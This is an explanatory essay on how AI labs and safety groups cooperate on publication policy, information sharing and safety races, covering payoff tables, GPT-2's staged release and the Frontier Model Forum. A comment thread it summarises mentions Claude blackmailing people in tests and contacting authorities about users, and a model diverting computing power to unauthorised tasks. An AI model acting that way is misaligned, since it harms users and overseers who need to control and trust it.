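# How AI labs and safety groups cooperate on publication, information sharing and tracking new developers

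## Who cooperates, and why it is difficult

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems also cooperate to a limited extent on keeping those systems safe. They exchange information about attacks and accidents, run joint tests, let outside researchers examine their models, and share some rules on what to publish. Independent research groups and governments take part in much of this. Most of the cooperation is voluntary, and the parties have very different things to offer.

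### The parties

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. All three aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Outsiders want to see a lab's models, including the unreleased ones, and its records of how they behave in training and in customers' hands. Because the lab holds these, it is usually the first to learn of an attack or an accident. However, it is not independent, because it earns money from the models it judges, and it knows little about what happens inside rival labs.

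Safety groups are non-profits, academic teams and government institutes that study or test AI risks and do not sell frontier models. Their main asset is independence, but they see only what a lab agrees to show them. For example, before GPT-4 was released, OpenAI commissioned the non-profit Alignment Research Center to test the model for risky behaviour such as long-horizon planning. The center could do this only because OpenAI invited it.

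Governments can use the law to compel AI companies to act. OpenAI's public policy agenda names three US state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents, whistleblower protections, and enforceable accountability. Legislatures and regulators have this power, but a government institute that tests models may not. Governments also know less about the technology than the companies do, so they can easily regulate too strictly or too loosely.

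New developers are organisations that have begun to build frontier models, or may soon, and have not yet joined the existing arrangements. They know their own plans but have little access to what the established labs tell each other. To join the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' main industry body, a company must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). A newcomer may not meet the first two conditions until it has already built a system that the established labs would have wanted to discuss beforehand.

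### The first joint bodies

The Partnership on AI, the first large industry body in this area, was broader than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind) founded it in September 2016. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), by DeepMind co-founder Suleyman, describes it as a forum for open discussion and for working out best practices. The founders planned to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics onto its board, according to *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (TelecomTV, 2016).

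OpenAI soon qualified the assumption of openness that prevailed at the time. In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In an unusual promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that there will be periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He does not repeat the Charter's promise or its remark on publishing.

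On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the Partnership, it admits only companies that build frontier models. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (OpenAI, 2023), promised work on safety research and best practices, and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks among companies and governments. These mechanisms were to follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it. One interviewee told Fortune (Confino, 2023) that it was up to policymakers to prevent lax rules that the companies standing to gain from them had virtually co-written. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement.

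Newer initiatives have different members from the Frontier Model Forum, but no group so far includes everyone whose conduct matters. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, and agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. Two of the six, xAI and Nvidia, do not appear on the Forum's *Membership* page. Later that autumn ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined several governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to some independent testing and to early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

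### Why each lab may spend too little on safety

The standard account of why cooperation is difficult is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. It starts from the observation that in most industries, a company that sells an unsafe product loses customers, has to pay damages or faces action from regulators. Each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A biased risk score, for example, harms the defendant rather than the court that bought the software. Regulators also struggle to measure the risk.

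Competition makes matters worse. Suppose that being first is worth a great deal and that safety work takes time. A lab that cuts its safety work can then expect to finish further ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, the expected order is roughly unchanged, but the systems are more dangerous. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each lab expects to do better by defecting. "Cooperating" here means only keeping safety work at an acceptable level, so the labs can still compete over everything else.

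Askell and colleagues use letters to represent the payoffs in this problem. The table below uses illustrative numbers instead, which are easier to follow. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B keeps up safety work | Lab B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps up safety work** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A cuts it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Write *a* for A's payoff when both keep up safety work (3), *b* for its payoff when it does so alone (0), *c* for when it alone cuts (4) and *d* for when both cut (1). Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B keeps up its safety work. Then A does better by keeping up its own if

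*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Cutting scores one point higher whatever A believes about B, so both labs cut, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have had. Trust does not help at this stage, because even a lab that is certain its rival will behave well gains by exploiting that.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust between labs, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a small gain for a lab that cheats while others cooperate, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Changing the numbers in the table shows how these factors interact.

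If fines or wary customers reduce the advantage from cheating, *c*, from 4 to 2, A should keep up its safety work whenever *p* is above one half, so trust can now change A's decision. Raising the shared gain *a* from 3 to 5 while *c* stays at 4 gives the same threshold. If *c* is 2 and a lone cooperator also loses less, so that *b* is 0.5, the threshold drops to one third. A legal standard can reduce a lone cooperator's loss. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives the example of the EU's restriction on lead solder. A manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell its electronics in the EU, so it posed little threat to those that had switched.

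Fear of disaster is a less reliable motive for cooperation than one might expect. If *d* is −1 and the rest of the original table is unchanged, each lab does worse when both cut safety work than when it alone is careful. Lab A should then be careful only if *p* is *below* one half, since each lab would prefer that the other do the safety work. Askell and colleagues note that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in such games. The reward for cheating must also fall (*c* = 2 again) before A does best to keep up its safety work whatever it expects of B.

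The visibility of cheating matters because labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab keeps up its safety work until it discovers that the other has cut back, and then cuts back for good. Let *r* be the chance that each round is followed by another. In the original table, a lab that cheats gains one point per round until it is discovered and loses two per round afterwards. If discovery takes one round, honesty is the better choice when *r* is above about 0.33. If it takes four rounds, *r* must be above about 0.76. Slow detection therefore removes much of the benefit of a long relationship. Very fast technical progress does too, because it makes the situation more like a single game, as Askell and colleagues point out. A lab that believes the next model will decide the race has little reason to fear later retaliation.

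In practice the labs cannot see each other's safety work clearly. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, wrote when he left OpenAI in October 2024 that the incentive to cut corners is stronger because it is hard to make credible commitments and verify safety levels (Fortune, 2024). Six months later, OpenAI wrote in its revised safety framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". A more charitable reading is that the clause is ordinary conditional cooperation and protects OpenAI from being the only careful lab. But conditional cooperation works only if a lab can tell what its rival has done, and a mistaken accusation could set off the spiral of distrust that Askell and colleagues describe.

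Someone outside the group may have to check its members. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results among operators. Askell and colleagues report that the institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, and suggest this may be because it is linked to a government regulator that can impose sanctions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Judging by the nuclear industry's experience, the lack of government oversight is a serious weakness.

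The analysis has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, whereas in many markets later entrants do better. It treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which its authors do not believe. It also treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, although a lab can do somewhat less testing than it promised or fall short without meaning to.

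### What the labs could tell each other

Cooperation is also harder for some kinds of information than for others. There are roughly five kinds, and who benefits and who is harmed by sharing them differs from one kind to the next.

**Safety methods** are techniques for training, testing and guarding models. Sharing them benefits other labs, users and bystanders. The lab that shares them loses little competitive advantage as long as customers cannot tell a safer model from a less safe one. The risk is that a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing it speeds up a less careful rival.

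**Weaknesses and threats** include a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several models, or an attempt to steal a model's trained parameters. Sharing the details helps other labs immediately, because they may well have the same weakness. But users suffer if they leak before a fix is in place, and competitors may use a lab's report of its own weakness as a sales argument.

**Accidents** and near misses are most instructive for those who have not yet had them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this case in October 2026 by comparing AI with aviation, where investigators study near misses even when nobody was hurt (The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). But a lab that reports an incident hurts its reputation and may be sued, while everyone else learns from the report. A lab that reports alone is like the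 lone cooperator in the table.

**Capability results** show what a model can do, including anything dangerous. Governments and defenders can use them to prepare, but malicious users can learn from them too. Schuett and colleagues mention research on drug-discovery models, which someone could use to design biochemical weapons. Rivals learn what is achievable and how far behind they are. Knowing that they are close may itself do harm, since a close race strengthens the temptation to cut corners, as Askell and colleagues found and as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found earlier with their race model.

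**Commercial plans** cover release dates, prices and the size of coming training runs. Sharing them has some safety value, because a lab that knows its rival will not release next month can finish its own tests. But companies could also use the information to slow down or set prices together, which may hurt customers, so competition law restricts such exchanges. Some information is both a commercial plan and a capability result, such as a warning that a model with a new hacking ability will be released in March.

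### What experts agreed on in 2023

Shortly before the Forum's founding, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts what AGI labs should do, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. To compare sectors, they used responses from 25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating across all statements was 1.39, and 98% of respondents agreed that labs should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

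Support was weaker for some forms of exchange between labs. The table loosely matches the five kinds of information with statements whose full wording is in *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues of their own work.

| Kind of information | What AGI labs should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Publish their strategies for making systems safe and aligned | 1.5 |
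| Weaknesses and threats | Share threat intelligence and news of security incidents with each other | 1.5 |
| Accidents | Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 1.7 |
| Capability results | Let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 0.7 |
| Commercial plans | Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.4 |

The breakdown by sector fits poorly with the idea that enthusiasm fades as the information becomes commercially valuable. Lab employees rated scrutiny by other labs at 1.2, against 0.3 among academics and 0.2 in civil society, and civil society gave notification of other labs its lowest mark, 0.0. With groups this small, the differences are not statistically significant, and the survey did not ask for reasons. The statement on accidents also combines reports to governments with reports to competitors, so its high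 score is weak evidence of support for reporting to competitors.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they concede that their list of experts leaned towards people they knew. The payoff table gives another reason for caution. Both labs prefer the outcome in which everyone keeps up safety work, so either could sincerely endorse a statement that "AGI labs should" do so. None of the 50 statements covered what a lab should do if its rivals did not.

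## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

Almost all the experts in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey agreed that labs should review research for potential harms before publishing it. Each lab still has to settle who does the reviewing, what reviewers look for and what they may decide. Its answers make up its publication policy, the rule for deciding which papers, code, data, findings and models it releases, when and to whom. The hardest cases are information hazards, which are true findings that could cause harm if they spread.

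### The decision in five steps

A lab should start by listing what it could release, because one project usually produces several things and each helps different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares who is helped by papers, code and trained models. The table adds datasets and dangerous findings.

| Item | Who gains most if the lab releases it |
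|---|---|
| Idea or method in a paper | Skilled teams that could use it but would not have found it themselves |
| Code | Less skilled users, since experts can often rebuild it from the paper |
| Dataset | Teams that have computing power but would otherwise have to collect their own data |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | People who cannot afford to train the model |
| Dangerous finding, such as a way past a model's safeguards | Anyone who can use the affected model, until its developer fixes the flaw |

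The lab then chooses the reviewers. The researchers know the work best, but they want credit for it, so someone without a stake in the paper should take part. Reviewers should also start early. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how several fields handle dangerous knowledge, warns that restrictions may become harder and costlier to apply once a team has finished its paper or model.

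Next, the reviewers estimate how soon others would make the same discovery and whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. Both estimates are uncertain, and most of the theoretical debate is about how to make them.

The fourth step is to choose how to release each item. Besides publishing everything or nothing, the lab can delay publication, leave out the dangerous part, restrict access to selected people, or combine these options. Scientists who found a new and highly lethal botulinum toxin in 2012 left its genetic sequence out of their first paper, but gave the sequence to colleagues who could help develop an antitoxin. Labs often restrict access to a model by letting customers query it over the internet while keeping the weights on their own computers.

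A lab can publish later what it withholds today, but it cannot take back what it has published. Wasil and colleagues want labs to take this asymmetry into account when the consequences are very uncertain. The asymmetry is smaller than it looks, though, because secrets leak. If each of 100 employees independently has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With 500 employees, it is about 92%. The 100-person example comes from Wasil and colleagues, who give the chance of a leak as 60%, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks the secret.

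Last, the lab sets a date to review the decision. By then a rival may have published the same result, or a developer may have fixed the flaw, so there is no longer a reason for secrecy. Without a date, a temporary hold can become permanent because nobody has the job of ending it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Many AI researchers borrowed their approach to deciding what to publish from computer security, where researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker before publishing it. Openness works well under these conditions because defenders can act on what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the same is true of AI research.

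How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. It makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply a paper but not capable enough to do without it. Code and easy-to-use tools extend this zone to less skilled people.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in every affected building. The design of a uranium centrifuge is an even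 clearer case, because it helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse, like the lock problem, is often hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Automated detection is also of limited help. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that an attacker can screen the model's output with a detector and keep only the articles that pass. Those articles are harder to catch unless the defenders retrain the detector on many of them. Large technology companies, which have to provide much of the defence, may also gain little from a publication, because their own staff could make the same discovery.

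Publishing AI research seems to make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though this conclusion is tentative. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, which may sometimes justify a loss of security. It also depends on the kind of misuse. When an AI system finds flaws in software, the same reasoning favours telling the software's makers, because they can repair the flaws.

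People who favour publication often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to set a norm, because otherwise every lab could use the others as an excuse to publish. But it is a poor way to predict what one lab will achieve by holding back. If rivals keep publishing, that lab is left at a disadvantage and the information spreads anyway, as with the lone cooperator in the earlier payoff table.

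Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is mainly about a different harm, the effect of openness on the race between developers. Bostrom expects openness to do good in the near term, because more people can use existing technology, but in the longer term it narrows the leader's advantage. For example, a lab that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety work and keep its lead. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to three months, it must give up half the safety work or let a rival pass. Bostrom is therefore more favourable to openness about safety methods than to openness about the science and code behind new capabilities. He also recognises that secrecy makes it easier for one developer to gain a dangerous amount of power.

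Wasil and colleagues add that even if nine out of ten groups are careful, the careless one may be the most likely to build and deploy a powerful model, and publishing to everyone helps that group too. They acknowledge, though, that withholding helps only if the leading labs are relatively responsible. Outsiders need to know something about a lab's research to judge whether it is responsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe count this outside scrutiny among the benefits of openness that a disclosure policy should preserve.

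### Review boards, questionnaires and responsive access

Wasil and colleagues propose three procedures that a lab could adopt on its own. One is a catastrophic risk review board with at least one member each from the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would read a paper's abstract and decide whether it needs a full review. If so, they would write a recommendation to the lab's leaders within a fixed period, such as two weeks. They could recommend publishing, withholding, or publishing with some details removed. The workload looked manageable at the time because OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to send only three to ten major decisions to full review.

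The idea comes partly from biology. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that scientists remove critical methods from a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then voluntarily paused such work for a year while scientists and officials assessed the risks and developed new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the paper, so the intervention only delayed its release.

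That board can only advise, and some scientists have said they would have ignored it. If a board is made up of a lab's own employees, its members may also fear retaliation for opposing a release their leaders want. Wasil and colleagues let each lab decide whether the board's decisions are binding. Given the fear of retaliation, whether they are binding may matter more than who sits on the board.

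*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that an outside "staged release board", rather than the lab, would decide which people and organisations see a model before the public does. When the lab decides, testers may worry that they will lose access if their results are unflattering.

Before a major release, the researchers would also fill in a questionnaire. The draft by Wasil and colleagues asks them to imagine that the release has led to a catastrophe and to explain how it might have happened. It suggests defining a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1,000 people or costs $1 billion. If the researchers can give a somewhat plausible explanation, they should consider other ways of releasing the work. They also have to say whether the release would speed up an AI race, how much it would help incautious labs, what would happen if every group released similar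 work, and whether a restricted release would achieve most of the benefits. Checklists have reduced fatal complications in medicine, though they seem to work best where staff already take safety seriously. A team that has already decided to publish can easily write answers that justify the decision.

The third procedure is responsive access, which Wasil and colleagues also call responsive release. Researchers write up a dangerous finding, give it a digital timestamp and store it in an encrypted private archive, with a note on why they withheld it. They publish when another team publishes something similar enough, or they may choose to publish after a set time. The timestamp lets them prove they were first. Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs in a similar way in the seventeenth century, by publishing it as an anagram.

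This would reduce the harm secrecy does to researchers' careers, but the second team would still take some of the citations and press coverage. Someone would also have to judge what counts as "sufficiently similar", and useful safety findings could be published late. If all the leading labs adopt the rule, each waits for another to publish, and a finding they all have stays hidden from everyone else. When the time limit expires, researchers should therefore have to publish or give new reasons not to, rather than merely being allowed to publish.

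### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. It held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news articles, product reviews and comments. Over the next nine months it released four versions, each with more parameters (also called weights) than the last.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI released with it |
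|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from larger models and a basic detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report and a contract that other organisations could use to share models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector |

According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it changed its position on withholding the model. In its August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the purpose was to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

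Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, four outside research groups examined it and the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result does not describe the model's unfiltered output. Cornell later scored the credibility of three versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

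A small increase over the previous version is reassuring only if the previous version was safe to release. If a lab only compares each model with the one just before it, small increases can add up to a large one without the lab ever judging the total risk.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on selected texts. The resulting models could produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. Researchers at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model. A group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

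OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector is wrong about 5% of both kinds. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts but also 49,500 genuine ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. With an error rate of 0.1%, that share rises to 91%.

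OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 between the stages of its release and found no strong evidence of it. Its staff saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build a similar model without its help.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version that month, using computing that cost about $50,000. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they produced. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months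 with the delay of about a month that is common before software flaws are disclosed.

Other critics disagreed about the danger. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected to the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the work was easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, supported the intention but questioned the fanfare. His institute had staged the release of Grover, and the software company Hugging Face adopted a similar approach.

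Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the final release on 5 November. Other developers had by then released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer gave much protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. In August, it had concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, was likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication.

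The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave outside researchers time to measure risks that people had only guessed at. Nobody knows whether it prevented any harm. The absence of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, that criminals had little use for GPT-2, or that OpenAI did not see what they were doing, and a single case is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

A staged release also fails if the later stages leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Researchers need much longer than that to study a model's social effects, generally weeks or months and sometimes years.

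### Four policies compared

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on the theory of AI safety, began keeping the results of its new research internal by default. It would release them only by explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. This let its researchers pursue an idea without first deciding whether to publish it, but it also deprived them of most outside criticism. When MIRI reported in 2020 that this research had largely failed, other researchers could do little to check why or to avoid the same dead ends.

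The Partnership on AI kept publication as the default. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership held a dinner with the company at which participants acted as a review panel for an imaginary paper. In 2021 it published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that research leaders consider those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences make them part of peer review. These practices take little effort and could spread widely, but they are less useful to a reviewer who finds a result that seems too dangerous to publish at all.

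The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that authors had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, summarises the article. The six-month figure comes from the newspaper, not from a published DeepMind rule. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini, its main model, look worse than rival models.

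Commercial motives are hard to separate from safety motives here, because withholding information serves both. OpenAI cited both in 2023, when it declined to describe GPT-4's size, training data and training methods. Its Charter had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations, but not the general public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this is a favourable case for restricted release, because software makers can usually write and distribute fixes quickly. The defenders' head start lasts only until another developer's model can find and exploit flaws as well. Until then, software makers without access depend on the selected organisations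 to find and report flaws in their products.

| Policy | What it covers | Default | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Results of its new research | Keep internal | Avoid speeding up dangerous AI |
| Partnership on AI, 2021 | Machine-learning papers | Publish and discuss possible harms | Make researchers consider misuse earlier |
| Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 | "Strategic" papers on generative AI | Wait six months | Protect its competitive position, by former researchers' accounts |
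| Anthropic, April 2026 | Access to Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Give defenders a head start |

### What a six-month embargo buys

The value of an embargo depends on how quickly rivals would catch up without the paper. Suppose a lab discovers a new training method and waits six months before publishing it. A rival needs one month to start using a published method. Without the paper, the rival would discover the method on its own *T* months after the lab did.

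If the lab publishes at once, the rival can use the method after one month. If the lab waits, the rival has it after seven months or after *T* months, whichever comes first. When *T* is more than one month, the embargo therefore delays the rival by

min(*T*, 7) − 1 months.

| Rival would find the method after | Delay from a six-month embargo |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 5 months |
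| 12 months | 6 months |

A six-month embargo delays a rival that is a year behind by the full six months but a close rival by much less, so it works best against the rivals that pose the smallest competitive threat.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them finds the method early. Suppose each rival takes 12 months on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. A single rival then has a 39% chance of finding the method within six months. With five rivals working independently, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is about 92%. The embargo can still keep the method from everyone else if the successful rival also stays silent.

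These numbers seem plausible, since more than five groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months. They had some help from OpenAI's paper and its announcement of what the model could do. Hiding even the existence of a result gives rivals less to work with, but it also leaves outside defenders without warning.

The value of a six-month delay depends mainly on what happens during it. If the lab privately tells the people who can fix the problem, and they need two months, even a modest delay may be enough. If it tells no one, the delay protects the lab's lead and postpones misuse by people who need the paper, but defenders are no better prepared when it ends. The lab could use its longer lead for safety work, as Bostrom's argument requires, but an embargo does not oblige it to.

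### Safety findings that stay inside labs

Secrecy can also keep safety research from the people who need it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws on accounts from current and former lab employees, expresses confidence that leading labs keep some safety work internal, but much less confidence about why. Many of the possible reasons are innocent: writing a good paper takes time, small engineering improvements do not seem worth publishing, and some safety methods would also help rivals build more capable models.

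Other explanations involve what the post calls "safety hoarding". A lab may want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if the law becomes stricter. It may also keep quiet about a safety method that it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab does not use it.

Even within OpenAI, accounts differ on how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both could be right, because French-Owen saw most of the safety work go into practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance in several projects to publishing research that drew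 attention to existential risk. Gao conceded that his own freedom to publish might not be typical. A former policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution.

Two researchers at Anthropic described a freer policy. One said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort. All this comes from a few people, some of them anonymous. The post suggests that comparing how often labs publish safety papers and other papers over time would be a better test.

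Readers of the post disagreed about the incentives. One commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for openly reporting that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Another replied that the criticism was fair because Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a desired feature. A third pointed out that the company's own report called the more extreme examples concerning. The dispute illustrates the risk of publishing such a finding, since readers could not agree on whether Anthropic was admitting a flaw or advertising a feature.

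Another commenter doubted that labs gain much by withholding research on catastrophic risks. Customers want a model that does not fail them, but a lower risk of human extinction benefits everyone, whichever company they buy from, so a lab cannot easily sell it as an advantage. The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money, and it is also a warning sign of more dangerous behaviour. If so, a lab has an ordinary business reason not to share a method that prevents such behaviour with its competitors.

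Self-driving car companies seem to behave similarly. In the 2025 interviews that the post describes, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The researchers suggested that companies should share knowledge essential for safety but could keep design details private. This separation is harder in AI. One commenter noted that much of the labs' safety research concerns scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, and that this research also helps make models more capable.

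These difficulties justify reviewing each case, but not withholding research by default. When a lab withholds a safety method, rivals may release models that the method would have made safer, and other teams waste time reinventing it. Reviewers should therefore have to name a specific danger before they withhold a safety finding. If they find one, the lab can still share the work privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. When time is the only obstacle, the lab could publish a short research note. The post also proposes letting outside auditors see labs' unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then say whether a lab has good reasons for what it withholds, without revealing the findings.

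## Setting up an agreement between labs to share threats and weaknesses

A lab that decides not to publish a dangerous finding can still tell other labs about it privately. A conversation between two researchers may be enough to share a single finding. But competitors that share information regularly need written terms, because each lab wants to know who will see its information and what they may do with it.

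The main example so far is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has not published the text, so outsiders know it only from the Forum's descriptions. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a voluntary "side agreement" to which every member is a party (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

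The Forum first tried the idea on a small scale. It briefed members on lessons from each other's publications, including OpenAI's reports on threats and Anthropic's descriptions of several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. The second is threats, or attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. For example, members might share the internet addresses an attacker uses. The third is "capabilities of concern", or abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

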